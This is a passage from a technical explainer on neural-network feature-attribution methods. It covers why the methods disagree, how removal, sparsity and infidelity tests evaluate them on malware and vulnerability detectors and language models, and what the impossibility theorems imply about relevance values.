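Interactions also remove this regularity. In the two-token detector, switching the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) raises the first token's value by 1.5 for the snippet (1, 1) but leaves it at 0 for the snippet (0, 1). Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they didn't simulate interactions or related features and used only simple, fully connected networks. Code has plenty of both interactions and related features. For example, whether a copy operation is dangerous depends on the sizes of the buffers. Their simulations are good evidence that baselines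 can cause much of the disagreement, but they don't establish that baselines are the main cause in code models.

### Different questions, approximation error and chance

Disagreement can also come from inaccurate or unstable answers to the same question. More computation helps to tell these causes apart:

- **Different questions:** no amount of computation will bring a feature's sensitivity and its contribution together.
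- **Approximation error:** with more points on the line, Integrated Gradients gets closer to its exact values.
- **Random variation:** with more samples, repeated runs of LIME should become more alike.

Gradient times input doesn't fit neatly into this list. In the simulated model, it gives X3 a relevance of 2, but X3's true contribution from zero is 1. If the method is supposed to measure contribution, this is an error that more computation can't fix. If it is supposed to measure the product of slope and value, 2 is correct. Developers can always defend a method by saying that it measures the quantity it computes, so it matters that they state in advance what it should measure.

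Krishna and colleagues found that methods on the COMPAS network split into those that measure sensitivity and those that measure contribution. This fits well with the idea that methods disagree because they measure different things. But the difference between sensitivity and contribution can't account for every disagreement. LIME and SHAP both estimate contributions by removing features, and they still disagreed on the medical texts. They weight altered inputs differently, may fill in missing words differently, and both rely on random samples. Researchers would have to change one of these at a time to find out how much each matters.

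A feature's relevance also depends on the model being explained. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares different types of models that predict equally well. It proves that if the process behind the data contains interactions, explanations of different model types differ by more than limited data or randomness in training can explain. Anyone comparing explanation methods therefore has to apply them to the same trained network, because two equally accurate networks may use different features.

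### Investigating and reporting a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same score and use features of the same size.
2. Compare their baselines and what they put in place of absent features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with much more computation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier steps reveal no difference.

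In the VulDeePecker snippet, LRP and LIME gave opposite signs to each of the variables `i` and `n`. LRP assigns relevance to the individual numbers in each token's embedding, which the analyst then has to combine, while LIME removes whole tokens. Basic LRP implicitly uses a baseline of zero, which may differ from what LIME substitutes for a removed token. LIME's values also vary from run to run. Any of these could have caused the opposite signs, so the signs don't yet show that either method's explanation of the detector is wrong.

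However, the four steps leave out some of the choices in the taxonomy. Two paths from the same baseline can give the detector's tokens values of (−2, 3) and (1, 0), and two LRP rules can give (1, 3) and (0.5, 0.5). Someone who followed the steps would report both differences as substantive disagreements, although the first comes from the choice of path and the second from the choice of rule. The second step should therefore also compare paths, neighbourhoods and redistribution rules.

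For published results, Sarpong and Commey offer a checklist of ten items:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and target score; the features and how the display treats their values; the baseline |
| The method | What absence or "nearby" means; the path or the choice of subsets; which formal properties the method has; approximation error and random seeds |
| The evidence | Checks that the values depend on the trained model; a measure of faithfulness or stability; known problems that may apply |

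For the two-token detector, the core of such a report takes two sentences: "The values are Integrated Gradients of the raw score for 'vulnerable', one per token, computed along a straight line from the empty snippet. With 101 points, they add up to 1.03 instead of 1." A reader can then see that −0.5 isn't the effect of deleting the first token. The checklist's ten items don't explicitly include the redistribution rule, although it is one of the five choices in the taxonomy and can change the sign of an LRP value. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an accepted standard. It makes the choices visible, but the analyst still has to decide whether they suit the question.

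### Training networks so that methods agree

To make agreement a goal of training, Schwarzschild and colleagues, in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a penalty for disagreement to the usual objective:

total loss = (1 − λ)·prediction error + λ·disagreement

Disagreement between two relevance vectors is measured by how weakly their values and ranks correlate. Only the gradient and Integrated Gradients are compared during training, because the penalty on disagreement requires differentiable methods. The factor λ weights agreement against accuracy.

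Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on three data sets with six or seven features each. On housing data with λ = 0.5, the gradient and Integrated Gradients put 96% of feature pairs in the same order, up from 87% with ordinary training. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although training used neither method. On electricity data, agreement also rose, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

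The penalty also made the networks closer to linear. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so the slope at the input equals the average slope along a path. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear with a different technique, agreement hardly improved. Linearity doesn't guarantee agreement, since sensitivities and contributions rank the two investments differently even in the saver's perfectly linear model.

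A network could also make explanations agree by making them all equally uninformative. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value. In the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of them among its top five features for 11.8% of inputs after ordinary training and for 9.1% after training with the penalty. Five features picked at random would include at least one more than 98% of the time. The explanations therefore still separate useful features from useless ones, but the test doesn't show that they rank the useful features correctly.

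Nor does agreement show that two methods describe the network faithfully. As Schlegel and Hänsch point out in discussing Krishna and colleagues' work, methods that agree closely can all be wrong. The alarm that either of two tokens can trigger is an example:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

For a snippet with both tokens, occlusion gives (0, 0), and so does the gradient, because the score is flat at that point. Although the two methods agree, an analyst who read their values as contributions would conclude that neither token contributed to the alarm. Integrated Gradients, with the empty snippet as the baseline, gives each token 0.5.

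## Can tests show which relevance vector is right?

Occlusion and the gradient both gave zero relevance to two tokens that could each trigger the alarm. To catch such cases, we have to compare a relevance vector with the network's behaviour instead of with another vector. Nobody has a correct relevance vector to compare against, so researchers test whether the network behaves as the vector implies it should. If a token is highly relevant, for example, deleting it should change the score.

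### The removal test

Warnecke and colleagues turn this idea into a test of what they call descriptive accuracy:

1. Rank the features by relevance.
2. Delete the most relevant feature and record the network's new score for its original prediction.
3. Delete the next feature as well, record the score again, and continue down the ranking.
4. Plot the scores against the number of deleted features and measure the area under the curve.

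A good ranking makes the score fall early, so a smaller area is better. Suppose a snippet has a score of 0.9. If deleting one ranking's top three tokens one at a time lowers the score to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the four scores, including the original, average 0.375. If another ranking lowers it to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, they average 0.6. The first ranking is better, although both end at 0.1.

Deleting a feature means something different for each system. For Drebin+ and Mimicus+, Warnecke and colleagues set the feature to 0. For DAMD, they replaced an instruction with one that does nothing, and for VulDeePecker they replaced a token's embedding with zeros. These are the areas for the six methods:

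| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

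The three white-box methods did best on every system except VulDeePecker, where LIME and Integrated Gradients performed about equally. The plain gradient did as well as LRP on the first two systems but barely better than SHAP on VulDeePecker. This may be because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while replacing a whole embedding with zeros is a large change. A method's success on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

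The random variation and empty explanations described earlier probably worsened the black-box methods' scores. The comparison also lacks a random ranking, so we can't tell how much better than chance an area of 0.869 is.

### Sparsity

Warnecke and colleagues also compared the methods by sparsity, the measure used earlier for how much of an overlay is coloured. With the relevance values scaled to between −1 and 1, it starts from the share that lies within a distance r of zero:

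MAZ(r) = ∫ h(v) dv, from −r to r

MAZ stands for "mass around zero", and h is the distribution of the relevance values. For the values (1, 0, −0.5, 0), half lie at zero, three quarters lie within 0.5 of it, and all of them lie within 1. The area under this curve is 0.5·0.5 + 0.5·0.75 = 0.625. Here a larger area is better:

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
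| Integrated Gradients | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.999 | 0.839 |
| Gradient | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.949 | 0.816 |
| LRP | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.964 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.757 | 0.752 | 0.833 | 0.745 |
| SHAP | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.813 |
| LEMNA | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.625 | 0.416 |

Sparsity measures how easy an explanation is to read, not whether it is right. On DAMD, the gradient's explanations are very sparse (0.949), but deleting the features they highlight has little effect on the score. If a network uses hundreds of features, a sparse explanation leaves most of them out.

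Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP overall, because both did well on removal and sparsity and always give the same result. Speed also matters. Explaining a VulDeePecker snippet took about 0.03 seconds with LRP or LIME, 0.4 with Integrated Gradients, 5 with SHAP and 6 with LEMNA. LEMNA took about an hour to explain the largest Android app. These results don't cover deliberate deception, and people can manipulate the explanations of all six methods.

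### What a falling score leaves open

A snippet with ten blank tokens isn't a program, and the network may never have been trained on anything like it. The network's score could fall because the input is strange, even if the missing tokens weren't especially important to the prediction. In an extreme case from Mimicus+, Integrated Gradients ranks a feature called `pos_page_avg` among the top signs of a malicious PDF, although every file in the data has it, malicious or benign. The feature can't help separate the two classes, but it can still contribute to the score relative to a baseline without it, much like a bias. Deleting it produces a file unlike any in the data.

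The replacement value can also determine which method scores best. For the saver with two investments, the larger one should be deleted first if deletion means setting it to zero, but the smaller one should be deleted first if deletion means going back to before the saver added the new $1,000. Each test favours the method that uses the same baseline. Warnecke and colleagues replaced features with zeros in most of their tests. Zero is also LRP's implicit baseline and the value that LIME and SHAP substitute, but SHAP's results show that a matching baseline doesn't guarantee success.

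The removal test also uses only the ranking. In the two-token detector, the gradient gives the tokens values of (1, 3) and Integrated Gradients gives them (−0.5, 1.5). Both methods rank the second token higher, so the test deletes it first and the score goes from 1 to −2 and then to 0 in either case. The test therefore can't show whether the first token counts for or against "vulnerable".

Some tests do use the values. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, include one called infidelity. It treats the sum of the deleted features' relevances as a prediction of how far the score will fall, and averages the squared errors. The detector has three possible deletions. The table compares the two vectors with a third, (0, 2):

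| Deleted | Actual fall | Predicted by (1, 3) | Predicted by (−0.5, 1.5) | Predicted by (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Second token | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Average squared error | | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

If we delete only one token at a time, (1, 3) is perfect. If we count all three deletions equally, (−0.5, 1.5) does better than (1, 3), but (0, 2), which gives the first token no relevance, does better than both. So whether the first token's relevance should be positive, negative or zero depends on which deletions the test includes.

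Signs are a problem in real networks too. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compares the relevance of 116 components of a language model's internal values with what happens when the researchers change each component, and it scores size and sign separately. For a small neural network that takes the components as input, the rank correlation for size was 0.28 with both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is modest but unlikely to be chance. Neither method had a significant correlation for sign.

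When a linear classifier replaced the small network, the classifier's own weights predicted direction fairly well (0.41), while SHAP and Integrated Gradients again did not (−0.05). This may be another case where sensitivity and contribution differ, since the sign of a contribution also depends on whether the component is above or below its baseline.

The summation property can't show which relevance vector is right either, because it fixes only the total of the vector's entries. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, reports that checking this property and running removal tests can also lead to different conclusions about explanations of language models.

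### Retraining and other repairs

One way to deal with unnatural inputs is to train a new network on them. Researchers delete the highest-ranked features from every training and test example, train the network on what remains, and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. The new network was trained on inputs with gaps, so it should not make errors merely because the gaps are unfamiliar.

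But after retraining, the test measures a different network. Suppose a detector relies on one of two tokens that always occur together. If we delete that token everywhere and retrain, the new network can learn to use the other one and be just as accurate. A relevance vector that correctly described the original detector would then score badly. Retraining is better suited to finding which features carry information in the data. It also takes a lot of computation, since every ranking needs its own training runs.

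*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes altered inputs part of the original training instead. Its definition of faithfulness has two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the relevance values predict the effects of a chosen set of changes to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model has learned from inputs with changes of that kind, such as masked tokens.

By this standard, gradients fail the first condition because they describe changes much smaller than the ones people care about. Methods that delete features fail the second condition if the model was never trained on inputs with such gaps. Because the definition specifies the changes in advance, two methods can no longer both count as successful by answering different questions. The definition is most useful to people building a new model, because an existing detector may not have had the necessary training.

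Another approach is to learn the ranking from the test. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model's internal components, such as neurons and attention heads. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components unchanged, and replaces the values of the rest with those from a different input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. On the hidden test set of a public benchmark, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95.

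This lead is unsurprising because the method trains on nearly the same task that the benchmark uses. The result shows that the learned order also works on new examples, but not that it would still score best if the benchmark replaced the components' values in some other way.

Arora and colleagues also point out a flaw in the benchmark's score, which is the area under a curve. A random order scores about 0.25 because the model recovers its behaviour as the second half of the components returns. The first 10% of the components, which an analyst would look at before the rest, cover only a tenth of the area's width. Areas under removal curves can have the same weakness, so the full curve is more informative than a single number.

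### Testing explanations of language models

A language model's input includes the words it has already written, which makes it easy to test the wrong thing. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If a relevance vector explains "noir" by the words of the prompt alone, the test should delete words only from the prompt, leave "Le chien est" in place, and measure the new probability of "noir". Letting the model translate the sentence again would test a different claim.

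The distinction matters because the model's own words can receive much of the relevance. In Nguyen's experiment with 120 questions, Integrated Gradients gave 29% of the relevance to the model's earlier output and 25% to the question. Someone who wants to know what mattered in the question shouldn't conclude from these percentages that the question was unimportant.

Language models can also fill gaps from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests explanations of biographies by deleting sentences from the input. It finds that deletion has a limited effect with every method, because the models can write plausible text without the deleted sentences. A small change may therefore mean that the model could supply the facts from memory, even if it used the sentence when it was there.

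Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, study Zhao and Shan's softer form of removal, which scales each word's relevance to between 0 and 1 and uses it as a probability. One test keeps each word with that probability, which should preserve the model's output if the explanation is good. The other removes each word with that probability, which should then change the output a lot. Both tests measure changes in the model's next-token probabilities.

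Huang and Chan noticed that methods with higher average relevance values keep or remove more words, regardless of how good the methods are. For film reviews, random relevance values kept 80 words on average, Integrated Gradients kept 18, and Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time, kept 8. In the test that keeps words, random values scored better than Integrated Gradients (0.132 against 0.089) because they kept more of the review.

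Their repair raises all the relevance values from a method to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

(s1^α + ... + sm^α) / m = π

Suppose one method gives two words the values (0.8, 0.2) and another gives them (0.64, 0.04). The original test keeps an average of 1 word for the first method and 0.68 for the second. With π = 0.5, the first method's values stay the same, and taking square roots turns the second method's values into (0.8, 0.2). The methods now get equal scores, which is reasonable because they differed only in scale. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

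They applied the new tests to two medium-sized models and a larger one, using three classification and two text-generation data sets. They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the classification data, counting how often the predicted class changed. The table shows which method had the best average:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top tokens first | Value Zeroing | Attention | – |
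| Insert the top tokens first | DeepLIFT | Gradient | – |
| Remove words, with fixed π | Grad-ELLM | Grad-ELLM | Grad-ELLM |
| Keep words, with fixed π | No clear leader | No clear leader | Attention |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Its consistent lead in one test is less impressive than it looks, because they chose the number of layers it uses for each data set and model by comparing scores on these same tests, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. Integrated Gradients had only 16 points on its path, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary. When Huang and Chan held the attention weights fixed during removal, no method clearly led in that test.

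Most methods beat random values only when π was above 0.5. On the 70-billion-parameter model, random values did better than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input in the test that removes words. Controlling the number of words makes the comparison fairer but doesn't clearly show which method is best.

Shilpika and colleagues compared explanations across six small language models, with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Their own method doesn't delete a token. It considers every token that could stand in the same place, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt:

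relevance = log(probability of the answer with the actual token / average probability with the possible tokens)

Suppose only two tokens fit, and they have equal weight. The answer has a probability of 0.6 with the actual token and 0.2 with the other, so the average is 0.4 and the relevance is log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. The method avoids gaps in the prompt but takes a lot of computation, because it tries every token in the model's vocabulary at each position.

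Shilpika and colleagues used infidelity and three removal tests to compare their method with gradient times input, a Shapley-based gradient method, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent, which also replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. They report that it performed better than or close to the others in most cases. But they used only seven prompts, and their deletion test replaces tokens instead of leaving gaps, which may favour methods that replace tokens.

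The two studies don't provide a common ranking. Only gradient times input and ReAGent appear in both, and neither study includes the other's new method. Gradient times input beat ReAGent on average in all of Huang and Chan's deletion and insertion tests, but Shilpika and colleagues present their results as charts for each model, without an overall ranking. In each study, the new method does well in tests that its inventors selected. Someone choosing a method would do better to run the removal test on their own model and compare the results with those from a random ranking.

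### Known flaws as the right answer

Researchers can also use problems with known answers. In simulations such as Koenen and Wright's, they know the formula behind the data, although the network may have learned a slightly different one. In real programs, they often know which lines contain the flaw.

In *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues use these lines to define Detection Alignment, the score from 0 to 1 used in the earlier comparison of three code detectors. One of them, LineVul, is very good at identifying vulnerable functions, with an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 means that it finds every vulnerable function and raises no false alarms. But its alignment is only 0.085 to 0.121, depending on the explanation method. Pintore and colleagues conclude that such detectors mostly base correct warnings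 on harmless lines and have probably learned misleading patterns.

A low score doesn't prove this, partly because the measure is strict. Suppose a function has 20 lines, and the flawed line gets the maximum relevance of 1 while the others get 0.3 each. The explanation ranks the flawed line first, but its alignment is only 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 0.15.

The data lower the scores further. Of the 1,055 vulnerable functions, 426 were too long for the detectors, which received only the first 510 tokens. If the flaw came later, no explanation method could have highlighted it. A vulnerable function that the detector misses also scores 0. This probably explains why some detectors trained on another collection, PrimeVul, had alignments close to zero.

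A good detector may also need lines that nobody would call flawed. In the buffer overflow described earlier, the mistake is in the `memmove` line, but that line is dangerous only because an earlier one reserves too little space. A detector that based its decision on the cause of the overflow would use both lines, and Detection Alignment would give it a lower score for using the earlier one.

Some evidence suggests that the detectors themselves are at fault. In one function, the flaw was an unsafe call to `strcpy`, but a detector trained on the Devign collection gave high relevance to a harmless line with `memcpy`. Among Devign's vulnerable functions, 766 contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with danger. This is plausible, but they don't give the counts for safe functions, where `memcpy` may also be common.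 The relevance values in this example also came from attention weights, which don't show how a line affected the score.

Pintore and colleagues acknowledge that separate tests of the explanation methods could help distinguish a faulty detector from a faulty explanation. A more direct check, which needs no relevance vector, is to repair the flaw in the function and run the detector again. If the detector still classifies the function as vulnerable, its warning doesn't depend on the flaw.

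### Reducing a program to what is enough

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, also test the network directly. Their tool, SIVAND, deletes as much of a program as it can without changing the prediction. It uses delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to shrink an input that makes software crash:

1. Split the program into two parts and check whether either part alone gets the same prediction.
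2. If not, check whether the program keeps its prediction without one of the parts.
3. If a smaller version works, continue with that version. Otherwise, split the program into smaller parts.
4. Stop when deleting any single remaining token would change the prediction.

In one example, a model called Code2Vec had to guess the name of a Java method from its contents, and correctly answered `onCreate`. A programmer could infer this from several clues, including calls that are typical of Android apps. SIVAND reduced the method to

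`d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate ();}`

and the model still gave the right name, with a score of 0.79. It didn't need the Android clues, only the call to another method named `onCreate`.

Rabin and colleagues tested four models on two tasks. SIVAND removed 61% to 62% of the removable tokens on average when the task was naming methods, and 89% to 94% when it was finding a wrongly used variable. Wrong predictions needed about as little code as correct ones. They conclude that the models rely on a few simple patterns and make little use of the program as a whole.

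A reduced program supports a more definite claim than a relevance vector does, because anyone can run the model on it and confirm that the remaining code is enough to produce the same prediction. But it may not include everything the network used. If either of two tokens can trigger an alarm and a snippet contains both, SIVAND deletes one and keeps the other, even if the network responded to both. The reduced program also doesn't show whether each token raised or lowered the score, or by how much. Suppose the two-token detector calls a snippet "vulnerable" when its score is above 0. SIVAND must keep both tokens, and the result doesn't show that the first one lowers the score on its own.

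The reduced programs are also unnatural, but this matters less when the prediction stays the same, because that shows the model can make the same prediction without the deleted code. The exception is a prediction that the model makes by default. If a detector labels an empty snippet safe, SIVAND can reduce a safe program to nothing, which doesn't explain why the detector labeled the full program safe.

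As with relevance vectors, the result of removing parts depends on their size. Code2Vec correctly predicted the name `main` for another method. When Rabin and colleagues removed whole units of syntax, the method's first line and an empty body were enough for this prediction. When they removed single characters, the remaining code included a call to `Main`. Either version is enough for Code2Vec to predict `main`, so neither is the only reason for the prediction.

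SIVAND could also help explain LineVul's low alignment. If a vulnerable function keeps its "vulnerable" label after SIVAND deletes the flawed line, the detector can predict that label without the line. If the label changes whenever the line is missing, but the relevance vector assigns it almost no relevance, the explanation is more suspect than the detector.

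## What can be concluded from a relevance value?

Relevance vectors have helped researchers find real problems in trained detectors, even though tests can't identify one correct vector. In each case, researchers used the vector to decide where to look but had to establish the problem by other means.

### Faults found with relevance vectors

When Warnecke and colleagues explained the predictions of Mimicus+, a detector of malicious PDF files, two features that count JavaScript elements dominated the evidence for malware. They then checked the data and found JavaScript in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the benign ones. JavaScript is a reasonable basis for the predictions, since its presence separates the two classes well and real attackers often use it. But the network relies on so few signs that, Warnecke and colleagues warn, an attacker might evade it by avoiding JavaScript or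 disguising it. The counts aren't enough to confirm this; someone would have to rewrite malicious files in that way and run the detector on them.

Other relevant features, such as the number of boxes in US letter size, had no plausible link to security. A relevance value does not show whether a feature is a real sign of malware or a quirk of the collection, so telling them apart required knowledge of PDF files.

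In Drebin+, which examines Android apps, the touchscreen, a launcher setting and the permission to use the internet often counted as evidence that an app was harmless. All three are common in malicious apps too, and Warnecke and colleagues conclude that their combination is an artefact of the data. Confirming this would require counting how often the three occur together in each class, because a combination can be informative even if its parts are not. The evidence for malware made more sense. It included the permission to send text messages, which a known family of malware uses to secretly message premium-rate numbers.

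The most laborious check was of DAMD, a network that reads Android bytecode. Its most relevant instructions in the malware family GoldDream were generic, such as loading a string or checking the length of a list. Warnecke and colleagues traced them to a method that intercepts incoming texts and calls and saves the details, which the malware later sends to an external server. LRP and Integrated Gradients picked out the same sequence in every member of the family. Warnecke and colleagues take this as proof that the network had learned a pattern that distinguishes malware. But members of a family share code, so the sequence would appear in all of them whether or not it distinguishes malware. To show that it does, they would also need to report how often it occurs in harmless apps, and that number is missing.

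### A relevance value as the answer to a question

In these cases, analysts used a relevance value only to decide what to check. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many methods, using the value without this check to predict how the network would respond to a change is not guaranteed to work better than guessing.

They treat the user's question, such as whether the score rises or falls when one feature increases slightly, as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the relevance values and answers by some rule, such as "rises if the value is positive". The rule's quality depends on how often it is right when the score rises and how often it is right when the score falls. Each rate is measured on the network where the rule does worst, because a reliable rule has to work on all networks. A user who ignores the values and tosses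 a coin gets 0.5 for both rates, while one who always answers "rises" gets 1 and 0. The two rates add up to 1 in both cases.

The theorem applies to methods that have the summation property and are linear. Linearity here means that if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, a feature's relevance depends only on its own term.

For such a sum, the two properties together leave only one possible value:

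r_i = f_i(x_i) − f_i(x_i′)

Here f_i is the feature's own term. The formula uses the term's value at the input and at the baseline, but not its slope at either. With several baselines, the average of f_i(x_i′) replaces the single baseline value.

Bilodeau and colleagues also make two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline values lying outside the range that the question is about. And the possible networks must include ones that behave in the way the user is asking about near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this. Under these conditions, every rule satisfies

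rate when the score rises + rate when the score falls ≤ 1

which is no better than guessing.

The proof constructs networks that a rule can't tell apart. It fixes the behaviour near the input and bends the function further away until the relevance has any desired value. Three functions of a single feature show how this works, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Score | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Relevance | Effect of raising x slightly |
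|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| B: 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls |
| C: x + 4·ReLU(0.5 − x) | 2 | 1 | −1 | Rises |

A and B have the same relevance, so any rule that uses only relevance must answer "rises" with the same probability q on both. It is then right with probability q on A and 1 − q on B. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule's success rates on the worst networks add up to at most 1. C has the same scores as A everywhere above 0.5, but its relevance has the opposite sign.

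The two-token detector has the same problem. For the snippet (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the first token a relevance of −0.5, yet raising x1 from 1 to 1.1 raises the score from 1 to 1.1. The mismatch here comes from the interaction between the tokens, but A, B and C show that it can arise with only one feature.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that values satisfying completeness (the summation property) and linearity cannot be used to infer how the network behaves near the input. It is sometimes misreported, for example in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP has both if it fills in missing features independently. Integrated Gradients also has both, given mild conditions on the smoothness of the network.

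A method that lacks one of the properties falls outside the theorem, but it isn't necessarily informative. Arora and colleagues show that their learned scores for a language model's components have neither property. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing in their method, so the total is arbitrary. This doesn't establish whether the scores predict the effect of a small change.

Unlike token embeddings, which are continuous, some features are either present or absent, such as an app's permissions, and the theorem also doesn't directly cover these. If the score is a sum of separate terms and the baseline is the input without the feature, the formula above gives exactly the effect of deleting the feature. Errors in the relevance values of such features come from interactions between features.

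The two rates refer to the worst networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the sign is wrong on average, for very simple models. In one case, the score is a·x² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1. If the baselines are −0.87 and 0.87, the relevance is about 0.25a − 1. With a = 1, the slope is 1 and the relevance is −0.75. The slope and the relevance have different signs for 31% of models drawn this way, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the rate is at least a quarter for a wider family of such models.

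### Eight datasets

Networks trained on real data might still be well behaved enough for relevance values to work. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, with subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they asked two questions about individual features:

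- Would increasing the feature raise the output more than decreasing it? A refused loan applicant would want to know this.
- Does the output respond unusually strongly to the feature? This helps to find out whether a network uses something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

They found the true answers by moving each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and running the network. They then tried to predict these answers from the sign and size of the relevance values, using 40 thresholds.

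SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. Integrated Gradients generally did better when its baseline was each feature's lowest value rather than zero, but a user wouldn't know this in advance.

Both questions concern small changes, which favours methods based only on the network's behaviour near the input. The results therefore don't show that SHAP divides the score badly, but they are good evidence against the practice of using its values to advise loan applicants. The image results are harder to interpret because the features were single pixels, and a single pixel rarely makes much difference to a network.

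A gradient correctly describes sufficiently small changes, but it doesn't show how small they must be, because that depends on how quickly the slope changes nearby. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this limitation precise. It starts with all the functions that agree with the network's prediction for one input, then keeps only those that would also have the same explanation. The explanation is called informative if the remaining set is less complex by a standard measure from learning theory. A gradient is not informative if the network could be any differentiable function, but it is informative if the slopes and their rates of change are known to be small. Similarly, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for trees with few levels.

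These results depend on what the user already knows about the network. A developer can supply knowledge the user lacks by guaranteeing that the explanation stays nearly the same throughout a region.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know, then running the network on inputs chosen to find out. Suppose we want to know whether increasing a feature by up to 0.05 can change the score by 0.01, and we know the score never changes faster than the feature. If the score changes by 0.01 somewhere in that range, it must differ from the original score over a stretch at least 0.01 long, which is a fifth of the range. Each randomly chosen point has at least a 20% chance of landing in that stretch, so testing 11 points detects the change more than 91% of the time. If the feature has no effect at all, the test never gives a false positive.

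The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, with changes of the same size, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect at least 90% of the time. That is feasible for a small network but would take a lot of computation for a large language model. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the score can change, which few developers can provide.

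Many questions about tokens take much less computation to answer. To find out whether a detector would still flag a snippet without one call to `memmove`, we only need to run it once more. Occlusion is already such a test for single tokens. If either of two tokens can trigger the alarm on its own, we also need a run without both.

### Sign, size and zero

What follows from a relevance value depends on the method behind it. These are four values for the first token of the detector's snippet (1, 1):

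| Relevance | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 1 | A tiny increase raises the score at a rate of 1 | Adding the token to an empty snippet raises the score |
| Occlusion: 1 | Deleting this token alone lowers the score by 1 | The whole score of 1 is due to this token |
| Integrated Gradients: −0.5 | The slope from the empty snippet to this one averages −0.5 | A tiny increase lowers the score |
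| Shapley value: −0.5 | Adding the token lowers the score by 0.5 on average over both orders | Deleting the token raises the score |

The sign of a relevance value therefore gives the direction of an effect only for the comparison that the method makes. Calling a token with negative relevance "evidence against a vulnerability" is accurate only as shorthand for the result of that comparison.

The size of a contribution can differ from the amount the score would fall if the feature were deleted. In the alarm with two tokens, Integrated Gradients gives each token 0.5, but deleting either one alone doesn't change the score. The two amounts are equal if the score is a sum of separate terms for each feature and deletion returns the feature to its baseline value.

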